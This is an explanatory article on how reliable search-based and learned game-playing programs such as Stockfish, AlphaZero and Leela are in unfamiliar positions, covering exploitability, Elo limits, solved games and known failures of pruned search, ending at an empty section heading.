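# How reliable search-based and learned game-playing systems are outside their training conditions

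## How search and learning choose a move, and what reliability means

A game-playing program takes a position in a game and returns a move. Programmers have built them since the 1950s, first for chess and checkers and later for Go, poker and video games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Programs choose moves in two basic ways. They can search, which means generating possible continuations from the rules and comparing where they lead. They can also apply patterns learned from data, which modern programs store in a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values set during training. Most strong programs combine the two.

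These programs are famous mostly for games played from the normal starting position, under the usual rules, against familiar kinds of opponents. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now encounters. How well a program handles such a shift depends a good deal on which of its parts chooses its moves.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

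Two players, Max and Min, play a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Max moves once, Min replies, and the game ends with a score that Max wants high and Min wants low. Max has three possible moves, and Min has two possible replies to each.

| Max's move | Scores after Min's two replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5 | 3 |
| B | 2, 9 | 2 |
| C | 6, 4 | 4 |

*Minimax* fills in the last column by working backwards from the end. After A, Min will pick the reply that leads to 3, so A is worth 3 to Max. B is likewise worth 2 and C is worth 4, so Max plays C. The 9 is the highest score in the tree, but it doesn't affect the choice because Min will never allow it. In a longer game, minimax repeats these two steps, taking the smallest value at Min's turns and the largest at Max's, until it reaches the current position. It tries every move because, as Plaat (2026)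 explains in *Learning to Play*, a move that looks harmless can hide a deep attack.

*Alpha-beta* gets the same answer with less work. It searches the tree in order and keeps track of the best score Max can already guarantee, which is 3 after A. The first reply to B leads to 2, so Min can hold B to 2 or less. The other reply could lower B's value but not raise it, so B can't beat A, and alpha-beta skips the 9. It then reads both scores under C and returns C with a value of 4, having looked at five of the six end positions.

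How many positions alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which it examines them. If the 9 had come before the 2, it would have scored both. A game with 36 legal moves at every turn has 36⁴, or 1,679,616, positions four moves ahead, and alpha-beta with perfect ordering needs to score only 2,591 of them.

An *exhaustive* search accounts for every continuation that could change the result, so its answer is proved even if alpha-beta pruning skipped most of the tree. Hsu (2012), in *α-β Pruning*, distinguishes exact methods, where a mathematical proof guarantees that the skipped branches do not contain the solution, from approximate ones. Chess programs often use an approximate method called null-move pruning. The program checks whether the position would still be good enough if the player passed. If so, it assumes that some real move must be at least as good and drops the branch. Silver,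 Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note that this assumption fails in *zugzwang*, a position in which the player would rather pass than make any of the available moves. Programs use simple tests to guess when zugzwang is unlikely. Such a *pruned search* relies on assumptions about what positions are usually like, and an unusual position can violate them even if the program has no neural network.

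### Scoring a position before the game is over

A chess program cannot search from the opening to every possible checkmate, so it stops at some depth and applies an *evaluation function*, a rule or network that scores the position reached. According to Plaat, this combination of search and evaluation goes back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it.

For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version of Stockfish, a free chess program that is among the strongest in the world. It turned a position into a list of features, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the program first ran an extra search to play out any pending captures and checks.

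A small neural network has since replaced the sum. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that, in the first tests, the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 games against the handcrafted one, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. The developers had trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions from searches of moderate depth. Stockfish dropped the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1, in 2024. Since version 15.1, an evaluation of +1 has expressed a likelihood of winning rather than an advantage of one pawn.

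The proof behind alpha-beta doesn't cover the accuracy of the scores it compares. Suppose the scores in the small tree are estimates, and the evaluation function wrongly gives 7 to the position really worth 2. B now appears to be worth 7, the smaller of 7 and 9, and the search chooses B, the worst move on the board, even though it compares the scores correctly. Searching deeper often corrects such a mistake, because later positions are easier to judge and some are finished games.

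### Policy and value networks, self-play and Monte Carlo tree search

DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced by Silver and colleagues, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese board game) from the rules alone. For each game, a separately trained network takes the position and produces two outputs. The *policy* output gives each legal move a probability of being good. The *value* output predicts the result as a number between −1 and +1. Some systems use a separate network for each output, and the terms *policy network* and *value network* cover both designs.

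The training data come from *self-play*, games between the system and copies of itself. AlphaZero begins with random network weights, so its first games are close to random. Each finished game has a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1, and each move in it came from a search that produced a probability distribution π over the legal moves. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

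The first term penalises a value v that differs from the game's result, the second penalises a policy p that differs from the outcome of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games. One weakness is that the labels are crude. Zhou and Riis (2022) explain in *Impartial Games* that every position the winner passed through counts as a winning one, even if the winner would have lost from there without a later blunder by the opponent. Early in training, many labels are wrong for this reason.

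AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), a method from 2006 that grows a search tree unevenly. In each round, it follows a path from the current position to the edge of the tree, choosing moves with a formula that balances preferences for few visits, a high policy probability and a high average value. It adds a new position there, scores it with the value network and includes the score in the averages along the path. After the last round, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. Plaat recalls that this selective search looked strange to researchers brought up on minimax, because it misses some moves by design.

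MCTS picks Min's replies by how well they turn out for Min, so with enough visits its averages approach the minimax values. If it gave equal visits to all six end positions of the small tree, the averages would be 4 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for C, and B would look best. Instead, visits below B shift towards the reply worth 2. After nine visits to that reply and one to the reply worth 9, B's average is 2.7. The search can still miss Min's strong reply if it makes too few visits or if the policy network gives that reply almost no probability.

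Zhou and Riis show both outcomes with Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's published design. In a position with a forced checkmate in two moves, Leela's policy network gave 61% to a knight move and only 16% to the winning queen sacrifice. The search switched to the sacrifice after examining 11 positions and found the mate after 15. In another position, from a game against Stockfish 12, Leela searched more than a million positions without finding a forced mate in five, although its policy network had ranked the winning move second. Zhou and Riis say that alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

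Strong chess programs usually combine search and learning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) sorts the strongest chess systems into classical searchers such as Deep Blue and Stockfish, networks guided by Monte Carlo tree search such as AlphaZero and Leela, and networks that play without any search. It adds that recent versions of Stockfish score positions with a neural network, while the search algorithm has largely stayed the same. Search speeds still differ greatly. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, and Stockfish 18 can pass 500 million on the fastest hardware. Stockfish 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network, so a systematic error in that network could affect both programs even though they search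 differently.

### Three senses of reproducibility

In the narrowest sense, a reliable program plays the same move every time it is given the same position. Alpha-beta search to a fixed depth does this when it runs as a single process. AlphaZero-style programs deliberately vary their moves during training, adding random noise to the policy probabilities and sampling some moves, so that self-play reaches a wider range of positions. Zhou and Riis turned off both the noise and the sampling when they evaluated their own program. A time limit can reintroduce variation, because a program given one minute will examine more positions on a faster machine and may choose a different move.

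Reproducibility can also mean that a second training run yields an equally good player. The evidence from AlphaZero and Leela is encouraging but limited. Zhou and Riis compare the two on a chess position where the best move is to the square d5. AlphaZero's policy network gave that move a probability of 10% and ranked a different move first, at 30%, while Leela's ranked d5 first, at 23%. After searching about four million positions, both programs chose d5 and gave White nearly the same chance of winning, 73.5% and 73.1%. The result suggests that search can lead two programs to the same move even when their networks initially rank different moves first. However, it covers only one position, and Leela's network was larger than AlphaZero's, so this was not a repeat of the same training.

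Finally, an outsider may want to recheck a claim about a program. DeepMind never released AlphaZero's code, so outsiders had to rebuild the system, and their version, Leela, matched AlphaZero's results against Stockfish 8 at one minute a move. Anyone can download and run Stockfish. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) comes from a testing site that estimates the strength of each development version by playing it 20,000 times against Stockfish 14. A program can easily have one of these properties without another. For example, a secret program may return the same move every time even though nobody outside can confirm how good it is.

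### Four kinds of shift

Sometimes only the position is unfamiliar. In Fischer random chess, the pieces move as usual but start in a shuffled order along the back row. When the Stockfish developers added such positions to the training data for version 15.1, the program gained more strength in that variant than in ordinary chess. Its learned evaluation had probably been less accurate in the variant before the change.

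New opponents pose a different problem, because a system trained by self-play has only faced opponents that resemble itself. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to beat one particular system, and it need not play well in general. Zhou and Riis cite work that used one against KataGo, an open Go program in the AlphaZero style.

Rules or goals can change too. Suppose the player who takes the last counter now loses instead of winning. A program that searches to the end of the game needs only a change to its rule for scoring finished games to choose correctly in the new game. A value network trained on the old goal will keep predicting results for the old game. In a hybrid, the search will list the legal moves correctly but rank them using the network's wrong scores.

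A change of appearance, such as different colours or an image moved by a few pixels, alters how a game looks but not how it works. This shift doesn't arise for AlphaZero, which receives the board as an exact numerical grid, but it can affect a program that learns from the pixels of a video game.

### Strategic soundness and exploitability

*Strategic soundness* is how well a way of playing holds up against the best possible reply, as opposed to its usual opponents. For two-player zero-sum games there is an exact measure. The *value of the game* is what a player can expect when both sides play optimally. Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020), in *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, define the *exploitability* of a strategy as

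value of the game − the strategy's expected result against its worst-case opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0 when a win counts +1 and a loss −1. Suppose a player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.25 and scissors with 0.25. An opponent who always plays paper wins half of the time, loses a quarter of the time and otherwise ties, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Paper is the best response, since always playing rock would gain 0 and always playing scissors would lose 0.25. The player's worst-case result is therefore −0.25, and the exploitability is the game's value minus that result, 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Playing each option a third of the time reduces the exploitability to 0. However, that strategy also averages 0 against every opponent, even one who always plays scissors, so a sound strategy can give up gains against a weak opponent.

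In chess and Go, nobody can compute the best response to a strong program. Researchers can only search for an opponent that beats it, and that opponent's gain is a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Failing to find such an opponent is weak evidence that none exists. Exploitability is also a harsh measure in these games. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as experts believe, and a program always answers the same moves the same way, then a single line that beats it from the starting position makes it as exploitable as a program that loses every game.

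The definition assumes a fixed strategy, and a program that computes its moves during play may not have one. Šustr and colleagues illustrate this with a coin game. The first player secretly picks heads or tails, chance openly puts the second player in one of two situations, and the second player then calls heads or tails and wins if the two choices differ. The second player is safe as long as the probability of heads, averaged over the two situations, is one half. Consider an algorithm that calls heads in whichever situation comes up first, calls tails in the other, and then keeps to those calls. Recording its call in each situation gives a table with zero exploitability. But its first call is always heads, so an opponent who knows this is certain to win the first match. Šustr and colleagues therefore define soundness for the algorithm itself, over repeated matches against a worst-case opponent.

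### Why a high Elo rating does not show low exploitability

The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which came from human chess. Each player has a number R, and player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings predict 0.5, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score.

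Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them. Dionisopoulos and colleagues quote ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela from one rating list in April 2026. That 208-point gap predicts that Stockfish would take about 77% of the points in games between them. They also quote 2895 for a DeepMind network that plays without search, but that rating comes from blitz games on the website Lichess, so it can't be compared with the other two.

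An Elo rating summarises a player's results against the opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the possible opponent that would do best against that player. If the rock-heavy player from above joins a pool where everyone else always plays scissors, it scores 0.625 a round, counting ties as half, and ends up about 89 points above the others. Its exploitability is still 0.25, but the ratings don't reflect this because no opponent in the pool plays paper.

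Adding the missing opponents does not fully fix the problem, because Elo rates all players on a single scale. If three programs always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, they will get equal ratings, and Elo will predict an even match between any two of them even though one always wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses the same game to show that ratings can be entirely uninformative. Elo can also fail without such a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. From the first two results, Elo would predict that A beats C only 57% of the time. According to the same paper, near-copies of one player can also distort the ratings, which matters for self-play because the pool of players often consists of successive versions of one system.

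How much this matters depends on the game. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that chess, shogi and Go are considered mostly free of cycles, while the video game StarCraft II is considered full of them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, however, points to cycles among Go programs and in human chess games. In a few small games, a perfect player gives ratings a better anchor. MoHex, a program for the board game Hex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* sets its rating to zero so that the other ratings show how far each player is from perfect play.

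### Champion and expert mastery

Soundness from the opening position does not cover most of a game's positions, so Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A *champion* gets the best achievable result against any opponent from the standard starting position, and may do so by steering towards positions it handles well. An *expert* makes the best move in every legal position that can arise.

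A true champion has an exploitability of zero from the start of the game. An Elo rating cannot establish this, but Zhou and Riis measure champion mastery in their own experiments by Elo against earlier versions of the same program. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish from each of the twelve most popular human openings, and took its clear wins as a sign that it had mastered a wide spectrum of chess. But by their own count, AlphaZero had played all twelve frequently during self-play, so the test used only openings that its training had covered.

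Zhou and Riis take their clearest example from Nim, in which players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The example starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. This leaves 100 single counters, which the players must then remove one at a time, so the first player takes the last one. A program that moves first can therefore be a champion at this game by learning only the opening move.

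An expert also has to handle the positions that this opening avoids. While the heap of two is still on the board, the right move is to take both of its counters if the number of single counters is even, and one of them if it is odd. Neural networks have trouble learning that kind of rule, and self-play gives this program little practice with it, because the heap of two disappears on the first move of every well-played game. If the program faces the heap of two and 57 single counters and takes both counters from the heap, as it always has, it leaves 57, and the opponent will take the last one.

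## Checkers, Othello and chess endgames: answers proved by exhaustive search

For some games, exhaustive search has produced programs that are provably champions or experts in Zhou and Riis's sense. Researchers call such games solved. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution.

An *ultra-weak* solution establishes the result of perfect play from the starting position, but not necessarily how to achieve it. The standard example is the board game Hex. Hex can't end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't identify any of its moves, and on large boards nobody knows what it is.

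A *weak* solution adds a strategy that achieves the result from the start of the game, whatever the opponent does. A *strong* solution gives the result of every position that can arise, including those the weak solution's strategy would never reach.

### Retrograde analysis on a six-square game

The usual way to build a strong solution is *retrograde analysis*, which works backwards from finished games. Suppose two players take turns moving a shared token along permitted routes on a board with six squares. A player who cannot move loses. The token starts on square E.

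| Square | Legal moves | Result for the player to move | Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | loss | start |
| B | A, E | win | 1 |
| C | B | loss | 2 |
| D | B, C | win | 3 |
| E | D, F | draw | left over |
| F | B, E | draw | left over |

The first step is to label the finished positions. Here the only one is A, where the player to move has lost. Each round then applies two rules to the unlabeled squares. A square is a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent.

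In round 1, B becomes a win because the player can move to A. In round 2, C becomes a loss because its only move goes to B. In round 3, D becomes a win because the player can move to C. Round 4 changes nothing, so the procedure stops. E and F are draws because each player can avoid losing by moving the token between those two squares.

The full table is a strong solution. A weak solution needs only four instructions: move from E to F, from F to E, from B to E and from D to C. A player who follows them will never lose. But if the opponent blunders by moving from F to B, this player returns to E and keeps the draw, although moving to A would have won at once. C needs no instruction because a player who follows these four never has to move from there.

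### Complete tables for Connect Four and chess endgames

In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a board seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins. Two people independently solved the game in 1988, but a complete table of results came much later. The program in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) first worked forward from the empty board to find all 4,531,985,219,092 positions that can arise. It then worked backwards from the full board to determine each position's result. One backward pass was enough because every move adds a disc, so no position can recur.

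Böck stored the positions as *binary decision diagrams*, compact graphs of yes-or-no questions about the board that let a program process large sets of positions at once. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory, so anyone with a similar computer can repeat it. The resulting table takes up 89.6 GB, or about 50 positions per byte. It shows that, of the seven opening moves, only the centre one wins for the first player, while two draw and four lose. The position counts match earlier ones by John Tromp, and the results agree with a partial solution by another team.

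In chess, a *tablebase* is a strong solution for positions with only a few pieces, counting the kings. Generators work backwards from checkmate, as in the toy game, but captures and promotions lead into other tables, so generators have to finish those first. *Op1*, an article on the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. To solve this ending, a generator needs the 175 eight-piece endings that can follow from promotions. If it considered only promotions to a queen, it would need just eight but get some positions wrong, because promoting to a lesser piece is occasionally necessary.

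Chess endgame tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces. The first public seven-piece set appeared in 2012 and was about 140 terabytes, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*. The later Syzygy format takes just over 18 terabytes. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. Marc Bourzutschky has solved 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, and Lichess has put his 63 TiB of tables online.

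His subset contains positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way on the same file. Neither pawn can promote without a capture, so moves that capture nothing stay within the subset, and captures lead to the finished seven-piece tables. About half of the eight-piece endings in practical games belong to the subset. One is from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw. The table shows that White was winning, although Lichess notes that the win is tricky to find even with a chess engine.

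In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, the forum user syzygy announced a program that could in principle compute the remaining eight-piece positions on ordinary hardware, but did not expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030. The existing tables are already used to check programs that learn, such as Leela.

### The checkers proof

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many for a complete table. Schaeffer and colleagues combined a table for the end of the game with a forward search from the beginning. They started the table in 1989 with all positions of up to four pieces, and by 2005 it covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, compressed into 237 gigabytes. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so a game usually reaches a position in the table quickly.

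In the forward search, a manager program kept the unfinished proof on disk and picked the positions most useful to settle next. Other computers, about 50 at a time in the final year, worked on these positions. Each computer first ran Chinook, the team's playing program, for around 15 seconds. If Chinook found no proved result, a second program spent 100 seconds looking for one, always extending the line that seemed to need the least further work.

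The manager used Chinook's estimates of the unsettled positions to organise the work. It first completed an outline of the proof by treating any estimate beyond a threshold as a proved win or loss. It then raised the threshold and filled in the gaps, repeating this until no part of the proof depended on an estimate.

The finished proof shows that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as leading players had long believed. Black moves first and has seven possible moves. For one of them, the team showed that one of White's replies leads to a draw and that the other six give Black at least a draw, so Black can avoid losing. For each of Black's other six moves, the team needed to find only one White reply that prevents a Black win. In total, they had to settle only 19 of roughly 300 three-move openings. They estimate that the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions.

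A computation that runs for years on many machines has many chances to go wrong, so the team verified all of its results, ran consistency checks and had some parts verified independently. Repeated positions were another source of error. Whether a position is a draw by repetition depends on the moves that led to it, so a program that stores one result per position can wrongly treat it as drawn. The team improved the algorithm to handle these cases. When they compared the main lines with published human analysis, they found mistakes only in the human analysis.

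Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that a wrong result for a position 40 half-moves into the game (a half-move is one move by one player) would almost certainly not change the overall verdict of a draw. But a program that reached that position could still lose from there.

### Othello: a proof guided by an existing program

Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they enclose in a line. The game has an estimated 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports a weak solution, again a draw. The solution depended heavily on Edax, a strong existing Othello program.

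Edax first spent at least ten seconds evaluating each of 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares. Takizawa used its estimates to choose 2,587 of these positions that would together prove the draw if their predicted results were correct. To check those predictions, his program predicted the results of positions with 36 empty squares, which Edax then solved by searching to the end of the game. When a result contradicted its prediction, the program recorded the true result and worked out which additional positions Edax needed to solve. In total, Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

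A wrong prediction in this scheme slows the proof but doesn't invalidate it. Edax took unexpectedly long to solve some positions in which one side was far ahead. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation function makes large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games, which would be a distribution shift.

The exact searches, however, have to be right. In ordinary play, Edax also uses pruning based on guesses. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a thread that the forum user ernest opened in 2023, John Kominek questioned whether Takizawa's modified version had removed all of this pruning. Edax's author, Richard Delorme, replied that Edax already turns it off when solving a position to the end. He then read and approved the modified code. He also ran the original and modified versions on 37 test positions, and they searched almost the same number of positions.

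Delorme's review is useful evidence about the code, but he did not repeat the computation. The computer science blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned that nobody had yet refereed the paper or independently confirmed its result. Yamana (山名, 2024) gave the same caution in a Japanese computing magazine article, *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*. Takizawa published his code and raw results, and ran most of the work on machines with error-correcting memory. Still, no one appears to have repeated the full calculation since, so the Othello result is less secure than the Connect Four table.

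### What the guarantee covers

A strong solution covers every legal position, so a program that uses one has zero exploitability from any position, even when it takes over a game that someone else has played badly. It has no weaknesses for an adversarial policy to exploit.

A weak solution guarantees less than a strong one. The checkers proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake, because the team didn't need that information to prove the draw. Takizawa likewise guarantees that his Othello program will at least draw, but not that it will exploit a blunder. A weak solution may also lack stored answers for positions its strategy avoids, although Edax can solve such positions from scratch late in an Othello game.

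*Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposes a middle level of solution, which covers every position that can arise if at least one player makes no mistakes. A program with this kind of solution can exploit any mistake by its opponent, but it has no guaranteed answer in positions that arise only after both players have made mistakes. For 6×6 Othello, the main search for such a solution examined about 43 billion positions, 32 times as many as the search for a weak solution. Takizawa also tried to list every position that can arise in the game, but ran out of storage halfway through the game, after listing more than 4.4 trillion.

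These guarantees all assume that the code is correct, the data are intact and the game follows exactly the rules used in the computation. Chess's fifty-move rule, for example, lets a player claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* describes a seven-piece position that White wins with perfect play, though Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the decisive capture. If the fifty-move rule applies, Black can claim a draw after the first 100 half-moves, so White's proved win becomes a draw. In the toy game, a rule that ended play in a draw after two moves would likewise turn D, a win in three moves, into a draw.

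The fifty-move rule can matter even when a position is still winnable. The Syzygy tables account for the fifty-move count, but the new eight-piece tables measure the distance to the next capture, promotion or checkmate. A player who always takes the shortest route by that measure may run into the fifty-move limit, even though an earlier pawn move would have reset the count and saved the win. Rerunning retrograde analysis under the new rule would correct the answers, but existing tables still contain the old ones.

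### Why full chess and Go are out of reach

| Game | Number of positions | Best solution so far |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | strong |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | strong |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | weak |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | weak (claimed) |
| Full chess | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | none |
| Go (19×19) | below 10¹⁷³ | none |

Storing a complete table for chess is physically unrealistic. The checkers databases hold 154 positions per byte on average, and at that density even 10⁴⁰ positions would take up more than 10³⁷ bytes. A weak solution needs far fewer positions, because alpha-beta search at its best examines only about the square root of the number in a full search.

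Checkers and Othello have rules that keep the search manageable. Forced captures in checkers soon reduce the game to ten pieces, and from there a precomputed table gives the result of each position. An Othello game lasts at most 60 moves because each move fills a square. Chess starts with 32 pieces, but the complete tables only cover positions with up to seven, and players can make many moves without capturing anything.

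Go is even harder to solve. Each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements, some of them illegal. Captures also empty points, so the board doesn't fill up steadily as it does in Othello. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time unless someone invented new technology. Takizawa thinks chess could be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

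## Stockfish: pruned search in positions no one has played

Outside the tablebases, Stockfish has to rely on pruned search. It adds five main techniques to basic alpha-beta. Some barely change the answer, while others are guesses.

| Technique | What the program does | Does it preserve the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative deepening | searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, until it reaches its limit | yes |
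| Transposition table | stores the scores of positions and reuses them when other moves lead to the same position | almost always |
| Quiescence search | plays out captures at the end of each line before scoring it | no, it ignores most quiet threats |
| Null-move pruning | drops a branch if the player would be doing well enough even after passing | no, it assumes that some move is at least as good as passing |
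| Late-move reductions | searches the moves low on its list less deeply | no, it assumes that the list is roughly in order of merit |

Iterative deepening adds little work. With 36 legal moves at every turn, depths one to three together contain only about 3% as many positions as depth four. Each search also provides a better move order for the next one, which lets alpha-beta skip more positions.

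Scores stored in the transposition table (or hash table) can be wrong about draws by repetition, as in the checkers proof, and about draws under the fifty-move rule. As a partial workaround, Stockfish's 2025 search code stops using stored scores to cut branches short once 90 half-moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move.

With late-move reductions, Stockfish first searches late moves to a reduced depth, then searches a move again more deeply if it scores better than expected. But it does not search a move again if the move's strength only becomes clear beyond the reduced depth.

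The developers usually keep such a guess if Stockfish wins more games with it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250804-1258* (2025) records one example, a rule that makes some late-move reductions larger. The developers had recently removed the rule but restored it after the version with it won 49,367 of 187,616 fast games and lost 48,824. That version also came out slightly ahead in slower games. A test like this can detect a tiny gain in ordinary play, but a guess that fails only in rare positions can still pass.

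### A loss beyond the search depth

The *horizon effect*, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner described in the 1970s, occurs when a program misses a loss just beyond its search depth. The program may even give up material to delay the loss past that depth.

The first game of the 1972 world chess championship, between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, shows how a program could miss a trap by stopping its search too early. Fischer's bishop took a pawn on h2, and Spassky trapped it by moving a pawn to g3. Spassky then brought his king over and won the bishop for two pawns. Counting Fischer's capture as the first half-move, the king took the bishop on the twelfth. A program that searched only eight half-moves would stop just after the king attacked the bishop, with Fischer still a pawn ahead. Quiescence search wouldn't help, because it would be Fischer's turn, and quiescence search lets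 the player to move decline all captures and accept the current score.

A slightly deeper search would find the loss. But if Black could first force White to respond to a pawn sacrifice, the capture of the bishop would come two half-moves later and might again fall outside the search. The program would then lose the pawn as well as the bishop.

Stockfish now searches far beyond this particular trap. One of the four titled players interviewed for *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) said that a good computer reaches depth 30 in a few seconds. But that depth is nominal, because late-move reductions shorten many of the lines searched.

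A short search still misses many longer traps. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) reports a test in which the developers gave Stockfish 6,554 positions from a collection of known forced mates and let it search a million positions for each. It found a mate in 3,337 of them, and a modified version found one in 3,437. These searches were short, since the fastest hardware gets through a million positions in about two thousandths of a second. The modified version failed the developers' test in slower games, with 19,423 wins and 19,519 losses, so finding more forced mates did not make it a stronger player there.

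### Zugzwang and the null move

Null-move pruning fails when passing would be better than any legal move. In 1777 the French player François-André Philidor published an endgame in which White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7. If it's Black's turn, every legal move soon loses the rook or allows checkmate. A null-move search lets Black pass instead, and if the search is shallow, it finds no quick win for White and wrongly treats the rook as safe.

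A somewhat deeper null-move search gets this position right, because White can pass the turn back. The queen checks on e5, then on a1, and returns to a5, restoring the original position with Black to move.

Players can't always pass the turn back like this. Suppose White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5. Each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other one. Whoever has to move must abandon their pawn and loses the game. If it's White's turn, a null-move search makes Black move instead and scores the position as a win for White, when White is lost.

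Stockfish avoids this second error by never trying the null move for a player who has only a king and pawns. In deep searches, it also checks a null-move result with an ordinary search before it drops the branch. Both example positions have few enough pieces for the tablebases, so a current version with tablebase access has the exact answer. The remaining risk is in positions with more pieces, particularly in shallow branches, where Stockfish accepts the null-move result without the extra check.

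### Fortresses

A *fortress* is a position in which one side has far more material but can't make progress. The Penrose Institute published an example in 2017 and reported that chess programs expected Black to win.

| Side | Pieces |
|---|---|
| White | king e2; pawns a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | king a6; queen a5; rooks a4, b5; bishops e5, f4, g3; pawns a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black's pawns, king, queen and rooks can't move as long as White doesn't move its pawns. Only Black's three bishops can move, and all of them are on dark squares. White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. If White only moves the king from one light square to another, the bishops can't check it either, and the game is drawn.

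This argument takes a few sentences, but a search has to find the draw one move at a time. Black is still a queen, two rooks and three bishops ahead at every depth, so the evaluation gives little indication that the position is drawn. The fifty-move rule makes the game a draw only after 100 half-moves.

Stockfish partly remedies this by lowering its score as moves go by without a capture or a pawn move. That helps once the players have shuffled their pieces for a while, but it doesn't identify the fortress from the arrangement of the pieces, so a short search by a current version could still report a large advantage for Black. The release notes for Stockfish 19 list no specific remedy for fortresses. In May 2026, the developers were still investigating a problem that Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) calls "endgame paralysis", although the entry doesn't link it to fortresses.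 Martin and colleagues note that some researchers have built separate programs for fortresses.

### When a deeper search makes the choice worse

Searching deeper usually reduces errors, but around 1980 the computer scientists Dana Nau and Donald Beal independently found game trees in which it increases them. Researchers call this *search pathology*.

A simple model like Beal's shows how it happens. Every position has two legal moves and is either a win or a loss for the player to move. A position is a loss only if both moves lead to a win for the opponent. If 38.2% of positions at one level of the tree are losses, so are 38.2% at the level above, because (1 − 0.382)² ≈ 0.382.

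Suppose the evaluation function mislabels 10% of positions at random. Without search, the program misjudges 10% of positions. With minimax search, it misjudges 11.7% when it looks one half-move ahead, 14.1% at two half-moves, and 16% at three.

The increase comes from lost positions. A lost position appears won if the evaluation function mislabels at least one of the two positions that follow, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Searching one half-move ahead reduces the error rate for won positions to 7.1%, but that isn't enough to offset the added errors in lost positions.

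In chess, unlike in this model, positions close together in the tree tend to have similar values, so a winning position often has several winning moves and one wrong score does less damage. Deeper searches in chess also reach more positions that are easy to judge. For these reasons, searching deeper normally helps in chess, but in 2010 Nau and four colleagues reported positions in two chess endgames where it led to worse decisions.

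### The learned evaluation on unusual positions

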